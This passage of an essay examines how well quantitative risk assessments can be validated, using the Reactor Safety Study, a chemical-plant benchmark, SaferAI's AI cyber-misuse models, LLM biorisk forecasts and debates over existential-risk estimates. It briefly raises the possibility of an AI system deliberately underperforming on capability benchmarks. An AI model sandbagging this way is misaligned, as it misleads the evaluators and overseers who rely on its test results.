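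The rule assumes a constant rate, but the number of nuclear weapons and of countries that own them has changed greatly since 1945. The assumption is even worse for AI. In the nearly four years since ChatGPT was released, no AI disaster has killed a million people. Four years without such a disaster give an upper bound of 53% a year (using the exact formula, which is better than 3/*n* for so few years), and even that assumes that the systems of 2022 were as dangerous as today's.

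An accident-free record is also weak evidence for a model that predicts accidents will be rare. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) give the example of a plant predicted to have one accident in a million years. They say that 40 years without an accident would be "negligible evidence" that the prediction was correct. As with the earlier factory that had rare but ruinous losses, a far more dangerous plant could easily have the same record.

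### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers can gather evidence faster by pooling similar machines, so that 100 reactors running for a year count as 100 reactor-years. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) came out, American commercial reactors of the types it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That put the upper bound at 3/200, or about one core melt in 67 reactor-years.

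The study's own estimate was one in 20,000, about 300 times lower. A record with no such accidents could have supported that figure only after 60,000 reactor-years, or six centuries with 100 reactors. So the analysts drew up thousands of accident sequences, estimated how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and combined the results. The work took three years and about $4 million. The analysts thought their accident probabilities were uncertain by about a factor of 5 in either direction.

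The commission later asked a committee of former critics, former defenders and newcomers to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that it had "greatly understated" its margins of error.

The committee found mistakes that pushed the study's risk estimates in both directions. The study didn't account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made its estimates too high. It also handled failures with a shared cause poorly, which probably made them too low. The committee wasn't convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. The arithmetic was also hard to check, because readers couldn't follow a calculation through the report.

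The committee still considered the method sound, and trusted the study's ranking of accidents by likelihood more than its estimates of their probabilities. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the record already implied. According to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, the commission then announced that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

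An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, agreed that the margins of error were too narrow, by a factor of 13, but argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. Dividing the study's estimate of the chance of a core melt by 12 gives about one in 240,000 per reactor-year.

### What happened to the reactors

In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The study had identified disturbances that force a reactor to shut down, small coolant leaks, and human error as major contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission didn't take this finding seriously enough in its research and regulation. The accident involved all three. Pumps failed and the reactor shut down, a valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and operators who misunderstood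 their instruments cut back the emergency cooling.

The study therefore did well on an intermediate prediction, but that doesn't confirm its estimate of one in 20,000. The table compares three rates with two records. The first covers American reactors, which had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The second covers reactors worldwide, which had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011. Three accidents had destroyed cores by then, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

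| Assumed chance of a core-melt accident per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years | Chance of at least three in 14,500 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 240,000 (with the industry's correction) | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 20,000 (the study's estimate) | 2% | 4% |
| 1 in 4,000 (five times the estimate) | 10% | 70% |

The record fits the top of the study's range much better than its central estimate, and it fits the industry's correction worst. The record doesn't show whether the range was too narrow, since one in 4,000 is still inside it.

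The percentages also make the comparison look more precise than it is. Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design from the American ones in the study. Stopping the count right after an accident makes any record look worse than it would a few years later. The table counts Fukushima as one accident, although three cores melted there. Those meltdowns were not independent, because a single tsunami knocked out the power to all three reactors.

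Analysts can check a nuclear risk model before any meltdown occurs by comparing its individual factors with operating records. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, says that risk assessments for nuclear plants assume far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience shows. If so, the assessments underestimate the risk of accidents to which those mistakes contribute. The group also objects that the assessments assume reactor vessels cannot fail, even though brittle metal forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close. This is weaker evidence, because the plant closed before its vessel broke.

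### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Agreement between assessors is easier to test, because researchers can give several teams the same job. The European ASSURANCE project did this from 1998 to 2001 with an ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the results. Seven experienced teams from six countries received the same documents and could visit the site and ask its staff questions. Six of the teams calculated probabilities.

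| Quantity | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that the connection between a truck and its unloading arm fails | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 480 | 14,000 |
| Yearly chance that a pressurised tank ruptures | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 77,000 | 33 |
| Distance at which a resident's yearly risk of death falls to 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
| Distance at which it falls to 1 in a million | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2 |

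A town planner who wanted to keep homes outside the one-in-100,000 line would therefore draw it 125 metres from the plant or more than a kilometre away, depending on which team's estimate she used. The distances vary much less than the frequencies, partly because each distance reflects the combined risk of many accidents and because a gas cloud thins as it spreads.

Most of the disagreement was over assumptions and data rather than physics. For a leak from the main feed pipe, one team counted failures along 10 metres of pipe, while others counted them along nearly a kilometre. Some teams reduced a pipe's failure rate to allow for the hours when it was empty, and others didn't. Teams even took different failure rates from the same database. The report concludes that knowledge of the underlying processes was mostly good and that the analysts' judgement strongly affected the results. It also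 mentions an earlier exercise in which the teams' margins of error were much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. The Lewis committee found the same fault in the reactor study.

The six teams agreed better on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All of them considered the sudden rupture of a truck's tank the least likely, and Lauridsen and colleagues report good overall agreement on the ranking. But the failed truck connection was the second most likely of the ten accidents by one team's figures and the seventh by another's.

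The seventh team ranked accidents by how many independent things would have to go wrong, without estimating how likely each was. Its ranking was completely different. Two weak safeguards can easily be worse than one good one, so a count of safeguards is a poor substitute for a probability. The same applies when a developer lists the layers of protection around an AI model.

### Whether an inaccurate model is worth having

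*Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) reviewed research on whether such analyses are valid. Several industries use them to design and license dangerous plants, but the review found much less academic work on validating them than their importance warrants.

Rae and colleagues searched for evidence on three claims made for quantitative risk assessment. The most ambitious is that its estimate of the total risk is accurate enough to support decisions. They reject this claim because a method can't be accurate if it gives very different answers when different teams use it. In the benchmark exercises they examined, including ASSURANCE, teams' estimates often differed by a factor of more than a thousand and sometimes a million.

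How much an error in a risk estimate matters depends on the decision. Rae and colleagues cite a study in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared five reactors with a safety target. For two of them, even the upper estimate of the risk was a tenth of the target. If those upper estimates were too low by a factor of a thousand, the risk would exceed the target.

The argument goes slightly too far if applied to every assessment. If seven teams give seven very different answers, most of them must be wrong, but one could be right. Benchmark exercises also include teams of varying skill, and a regulator might get better results by hiring the best one, but she would need some way to recognise it. Defenders of risk assessment often blame bad results on bad practice, and Rae and colleagues reply that this defence works only if reviewers can tell good practice from bad. They therefore drew up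 a list of flaws to look for, arranged in levels. The lowest level is for assessments that leave out so much about their sources, scope or methods that nobody could repeat them.

In the best-known reply to the critics, published in 2004, the nuclear risk expert George Apostolakis defended the method by arguing that putting numbers on the parts shows which accidents deserve attention first, helps specialists from different fields combine what they know, and reveals where more research would help. He chose not to defend the accuracy of the estimate of total risk.

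The reactor study supports him. Its analysts found that a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt in one type of reactor. Lewis and colleagues reported in 1978 that the affected plants had dealt with it. That improvement didn't depend on whether the chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 or one in 4,000. Touzet and colleagues go further and credit risk modelling with part of the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation.

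But these examples don't show that the numbers were necessary. Engineers who carefully traced the same accident sequences without probabilities might also have found the valve, and at lower cost. Rae and colleagues call it plausible that quantification gives more safety for the money than unquantified methods, but they found no controlled test of this. Researchers could run one by giving matched teams the same plant, asking only half of them to calculate probabilities, and counting the real weaknesses each half found. Without such evidence, the safest claim is that quantitative assessment is of *some* use, which is a weak justification for a slow and expensive method.

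### Existential hazards

Nobody can compare a forecast of existential catastrophe with a record of past ones. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020), Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox dealt with this problem by collecting published estimates and judging the methods behind them on four qualities: rigour, the treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. None of these is a record of successful predictions, so a method could score well on all four and still give a badly wrong answer.

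They concluded that no single method is best, but they criticized researchers on existential risk for often relying on poor applications of a method when better applications are available. That criticism holds even though nobody can check the final probability, because a reader can still see whether a survey's questions were ambiguous or a calculation treated related factors as independent.

Seth Baum replied to the review in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He found that the easier of its ten methods tend to give worse estimates. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability. A cheap precaution that clearly reduces a danger may be worth taking whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10%. But a government deciding whether to give up most of a technology's benefits may choose differently at 1% than at 10%, in which case the accuracy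 of the estimate matters a great deal.

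## Testing quantitative models of AI misuse

Multiplicative models are easier to test on cybercrime than on AI takeover. Common estimates put the cost of cybercrime at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a forecast that AI will greatly increase those losses could be proved wrong within a few years. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) modelled how AI might help people write worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread between computers and damage data. They noted that few published models explain how AI's cyber capabilities would cause harm. The non-profit SaferAI published nine such models in December 2025.

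### From benchmark scores to dollars

Murray and colleagues set out SaferAI's method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it. Each model estimates the damage from one kind of attack:

Expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and attack, which can give hundreds of scenarios, and kept nine that were realistic, mostly common already, and likely to become more harmful with AI. It then split the chance of success into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or stealing its data. A step belongs in the model only if failing at it would ruin the attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step given success at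 the one before. Multiplying these estimates follows the chain rule of probability as long as reaching a step requires passing all the earlier ones.

The baseline describes attackers who get no real help from AI. It is based on incident reports, crime statistics and security companies' data, mostly from the previous two or three years. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario.

To estimate the uplift, SaferAI links the factors to two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. An expert looks at one task and imagines an AI system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. She then estimates, for example, how often a criminal gang with that system would get its code to run on a victim's computers. Repeating this for harder tasks gives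 a curve that relates benchmark scores to the value of the factor.

This takes a lot of expert time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, SaferAI planned to ask each expert for 50 estimates, each with a plausible range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts, and one human expert looked through its answers for implausible values.

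A Monte Carlo simulation turns these ranges into a distribution of yearly damage. Each draw takes all the factors from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about several factors, those estimates are used together. Froolow's survey of AI risk lost this connection between one person's answers by taking each answer from a different respondent.

### What a Bayesian network adds

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends directly on the first. The analyst specifies the probabilities for each node given the nodes that point to it, and software calculates the other probabilities from these.

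Here is an invented example with two steps. One attacker in five is skilled and has an 80% chance of passing each step, while the others have a 10% chance. Averaged over all attackers, each step has a 24% chance of success, and multiplying the averages gives 5.8% for both. A network with arrows from skill to each step gives

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 13.6%

The network also lets analysts infer an attacker's skill from his results. An attacker who has passed the first step has a two-in-three chance of being skilled, which raises his chance of passing the second from 24% to 57%.

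Murray and colleagues chose networks partly because networks can represent shared causes like this one and take in new evidence. The cyber models use these abilities only in part. They capture one shared cause with arrows from the benchmark scores to the factors, since a more capable AI system can help at several steps. But no arrow connects the chance of success to the number of attackers, although a crime that succeeds more often should attract more criminals. Once the benchmark score and the expert are fixed, the models multiply the four main factors as if they were independent.

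A fuller network could also show how all nine models might fail at once, since they all assume that the benchmark scores are accurate. If testers don't bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate of uplift will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would matter more than any other uncertainty in the models.

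### Results for nine kinds of attack

The main results compare the baseline with attackers who have unrestricted access to the best AI for which SaferAI had scores in October 2025.

| Attackers | Attack | Estimated damage with AI, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Redirecting a firm's invoice payments by email fraud | Higher, with the largest rise of the nine |
| One to three people | Stealing data with bought passwords, then demanding money | Higher |
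| One to three people | Stealing passwords by email fraud and selling them | Higher |
| Professional gang | Flooding a bank or company with internet traffic | Higher |
| Professional gang | Ransomware against a small firm | Higher |
| Professional gang | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
| Very capable institution, such as a state hacking unit | Sabotaging a regional electricity company | Higher |
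| Very capable institution, such as a state hacking unit | Sabotaging a major electricity company | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Stealing weapon designs from a defence company | Lower |

For an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimates were higher again.

Murray and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the change in risk. When factors are multiplied, their contributions can depend on which change is counted first, so they compared the logarithms of the changes. For example, if AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success by a factor of 1.5, the damage triples. On the log scale, the additional attempts account for log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the increase, and the higher chance of success accounts for 37%, regardless of the order.

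No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI increased the chance of success in seven scenarios. A defender who tracked only the number of attacks, or only how many succeeded, could therefore miss much of the change.

The two lower estimates are suspicious. Claude's written reasons said that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But the drop also came from the way Claude stated its uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI calculates the mean from a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*:

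mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline damage per attack has a most likely value of $1 million, a range from $0.5 million to $13.5 million, and a mean of $3 million. Claude then estimates that AI raises the most likely value to $1.5 million, but gives a range of only $1 million to $2 million. The mean falls to $1.5 million, half the baseline, even though the most likely value has risen. Murray and colleagues found that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and that this lowered some of the results.

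They call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions directly on them. The direction of a result is also unreliable if it depends on how wide a range a language model happens to give.

### An expert, three false numbers and a language model

SaferAI tested its reviewing process by changing three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them, before sending the scenario to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

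| Step | Original estimate | False estimate | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | A little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle for attackers |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybercrime. The expert clearly noticed the third change, which was large, and his 60% for the first step is closer to the original value than to the false one. His comment "a little high" is weaker support for 70% over 90%. He also had a reason to look for faults, because he knew that some of the values might be false. The published log covers only the altered values, so readers can't tell how often he would have objected to genuine ones. At best, the test shows that the expert and SaferAI had similar beliefs about these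 steps, and both could be wrong.

SaferAI also compared Claude's estimates with one another. It gave Claude the same AI systems' scores on Cybench and BountyBench, which test similar skills, and the two estimates of uplift were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. An estimator that ignored the scores completely would pass this consistency check perfectly. Small errors can also build up when factors are multiplied. The largest relative gap SaferAI found was 5.7%, and if ten factors were each too high by that much, their product would be about 75% too high.

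The comparison with human experts is more informative, though it covers only the small-firm ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. If three such estimates were each 70% too low, their product would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the correct value. In SaferAI's simulations, the human experts' estimates of the rise in total damage could be more than ten times Claude's.

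Murray and colleagues therefore warn that all of Claude's totals may be too low. They also found that Claude sometimes predicted less uplift when an AI system could solve a harder task in addition to all the easier ones. This is a logical error unless the tasks were ranked incorrectly.

The human experts aren't a perfect standard either. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average should usually have given wider ranges, but some gave ranges that were barely wider.

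*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for using language models anyway, because they cost little, can update thousands of estimates as threats change, and leave reasoning that others can inspect. These are real advantages over a panel that needs weeks or months for one scenario. But they don't make the estimates accurate, and a fast method can spread the same mistake through every risk model that uses it.

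### Waiting for the damage to appear

Murray and colleagues say that if one of their models predicts that AI will raise damage tenfold, and consistent yearly records show no effect, this would be significant evidence that the model is wrong. This test is much stronger than the other checks because it compares a prediction with losses that were not used to build the model.

In practice, the results of this test are hard to interpret. The predictions assume that attackers can get round an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. If the damage doesn't rise, one of those assumptions may be wrong even if the estimates of what AI can do are right. If the damage does rise, AI may not be the cause, since ransom payments vary widely from year to year. AI systems also improve while analysts collect the figures, so it is hard to link a change in crime to any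 one level of capability. SaferAI's papers came out in December 2025, so they contain no comparison with losses in 2026.

A prediction about a single factor would be easier to interpret. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in the number of ransomware attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, which security companies should be able to observe. SaferAI also hopes to publish predictions before other researchers run experiments on how much AI helps people carry out attacks.

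Even then, somebody has to decide how to score an AI system on the benchmark. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI used came from an agent that found five flaws, which SaferAI had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. This is a practical way to get one number, but the real agent solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three harder ones.

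Results also depend on the choice of test. That agent found 12.5% of the flaws when it had to detect them itself. When Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) gave five agents a known flaw to exploit, they succeeded 32.5% to 67.5% of the time. They also repaired 45% to 90% of the flaws. These repair rates suggest that AI could help defenders a great deal, but SaferAI leaves this out of its models on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster.

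The method also stops working once AI systems can solve the hardest benchmark task, because they all get the same estimate however much more capable they are. Under SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter named Fabien doubted that benchmark scores were very informative about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic introduced in 2026. SaferAI replied that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its approach, and that it was working on adding records of real incidents and tests on simulated networks.

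### What the formulas leave out

SaferAI's formulas set the chance of success by a route outside the model to zero. Engineers often include this chance as a "leak" term, written ℓ below. With two independent known routes, the chance that at least one route works is

1 − (1 − ℓ) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

For illustration, if two known routes each have a 10% chance, the combined probability is 19% without the leak term and 23% with a 5% leak. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but omit it for simplicity. Its value would be hard to choose because it has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of, including any that only AI makes possible.

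Extreme losses are another weak point. SaferAI asks experts how uncertain they are about the average damage, not how bad the worst attacks could be. Suppose 99 out of 100 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who thinks of typical attacks might say $1 million to $2 million. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate total risk when losses follow this kind of pattern, and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

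Data are scarce even for the baseline. Criminals don't publish their failed attempts, and companies often keep attacks secret to protect their reputations. SaferAI also had to define its scenarios narrowly to make the factors easier to estimate. Adding up the nine results therefore doesn't give the total risk from cybercrime, which a developer would need when deciding whether to release an AI system.

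### Asking experts for the total

Fabien suggested skipping most of the modelling. He thought it would be more accurate to give experts a full description of an AI system and ask them how much damage it would cause in a year. An expert estimating the total can account for criminals crowding into a profitable kind of attack and for victims spending more on defence as their losses grow, which a fixed product of four factors can't do. Fabien thought these effects mattered more than careful estimates of each step.

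SaferAI's experts said narrow questions were easier to think about, and SaferAI found it easier to get the experts to agree on them. Fabien thought agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because experts who agree about every factor but disagree about the total must disagree with the formula, and publishing only the formula's result hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, whereas narrow questions help ensure that everyone is estimating the same thing.

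SaferAI cited three older studies in support of breaking estimates into parts, but acknowledged that they might not apply to its models. It would also like to collect direct estimates and use them to identify where its breakdown is unrealistic, but it hasn't had the time or money to consult enough experts. This comparison wouldn't require waiting for damage to occur, though it would test the models only against expert opinion.

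Like the reactor studies that Apostolakis defended, a breakdown can also suggest where to act first, though only if the steps are roughly right.

### Epidemics and a trial with novices

Biological weapons are a much harder case because attacks are so rare. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, which rose to 1.5% if AI had several specified capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The institute describes the study as the largest so far of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons.

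A risk of 0.3% a year means one such epidemic in about 330 years, and 1.5% means one in about 67. Even this large a difference is hard to test against history because, by the rule of three, it would take about 200 years without such an epidemic to rule out even the higher figure. The estimates also combine every factor, including how many people try, how skilled they are and how far the disease spreads, so they don't show which of these the experts expected AI to change.

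Researchers can test some of the factors separately. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, with or without AI models from mid-2025. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without. The groups were about equal in size, so these percentages represent four people and five, and the difference means little.

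Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI multiplied novices' chance of success at a typical single task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI making novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. Multiplying the effects across several tasks widens this range. The table assumes that a process needs three tasks, that AI has the same effect on each, and that success without AI is rare enough that the multiplied probabilities don't exceed 100%.

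| Effect of AI on each task | Effect on completing all three |
|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 0.41 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 2.62 times | 18 times |

The top of the range is about 3.5 times the bottom for one task and 44 times for three. A trial that looks fairly informative about one task can therefore leave the product very uncertain.

The trial counts against any model that assumes mid-2025 AI made this laboratory work easy for a typical novice. It doesn't refute the median expert's forecast of a fivefold increase, because that forecast assumed particular AI capabilities and covered everyone who might cause an epidemic, while the trial tested novices with AI models that developers have since surpassed.

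Results like these can be inputs to a larger model. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti that starts from a possible trial result, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science students who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimates how much the chance of an epidemic would increase. A trial can measure the rise in that share, but the number of students who would want to cause an epidemic has to come from another source.

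### Whether a good record on short questions helps

If a risk estimate can't be tested directly, one option is to trust forecasters who have been right about other things. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about politics and economics that resolved fairly soon. There is much less evidence that they do well on technical subjects such as AI, or on events decades away.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance of various catastrophes by 2100 and also answered near-term questions that have since resolved. The institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people were on the near-term questions and how high they put the long-run risks. This doesn't show that the more worried and less worried forecasters are equally right about AI, because predicting next year's events may require different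 knowledge from predicting whether AI will destroy humanity.

Tournament organisers have also tried rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers about a distant event, since these predictions can be scored immediately. People who do well at this also tend to do well on short-range questions. But if the whole group is wrong about the distant future, the method rewards people for accurately predicting the group's wrong answers.

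### Whether governments should use existential risk estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. They say that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event for its probability to be reliably estimated from the historical record, and that there is no well-tested theory for calculating it, as there is for an asteroid's path. They accept that past catastrophes and technical breakthroughs can offer qualitative lessons, but think the numbers lack the justification a government needs to make its policies legitimate.

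One reply is that an estimate can be meaningful without a record of past extinctions if probability means a degree of confidence, as it does for Kaplan and Garrick. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still object that, although a forecaster may be 5% confident of disaster, that confidence doesn't by itself justify government restrictions on other people's work, especially when equally thoughtful people would say 0.001%.

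A stronger reply is that governments make this judgement even if they don't write it down. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion (invented figures). In terms of average losses, the rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance without it is above 0.02%. A government that rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not it states a probability. This doesn't make anyone's estimate reliable, but it means that unreliable estimates are a problem for both sides of the debate.

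SaferAI defends its models more modestly, arguing that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* quotes an adviser who asked, when work began on the nuclear Reactor Safety Study, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The comparison with reactors supports SaferAI's models better than it supports estimates of extinction. The reactor analysts could look up how often pumps and valves had failed, and security companies can count attacks. There are no comparable events to count when estimating the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity after doing a trillion dollars of damage.

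Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against estimates of existential risk and much weaker against models of ordinary misuse, because there is historical data on at least some of the factors in those models.

### What the European Union asks for

European regulators have already asked developers for estimates of risk. Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Touzet and colleagues note that the Code explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks, which include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

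The Code asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of a harm, but it doesn't require numbers. A company may use a risk matrix or a verbal rating instead of a probability distribution or a range of percentages. This flexibility is sensible for loss of control, where a precise figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has, but it is harder to justify for cybercrime.

Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Regulators would then rely heavily on estimates whose authors don't yet recommend using them for decisions. But later losses could disprove a company's prediction of a tenfold rise in damage much more easily than a rating of "moderate" risk.
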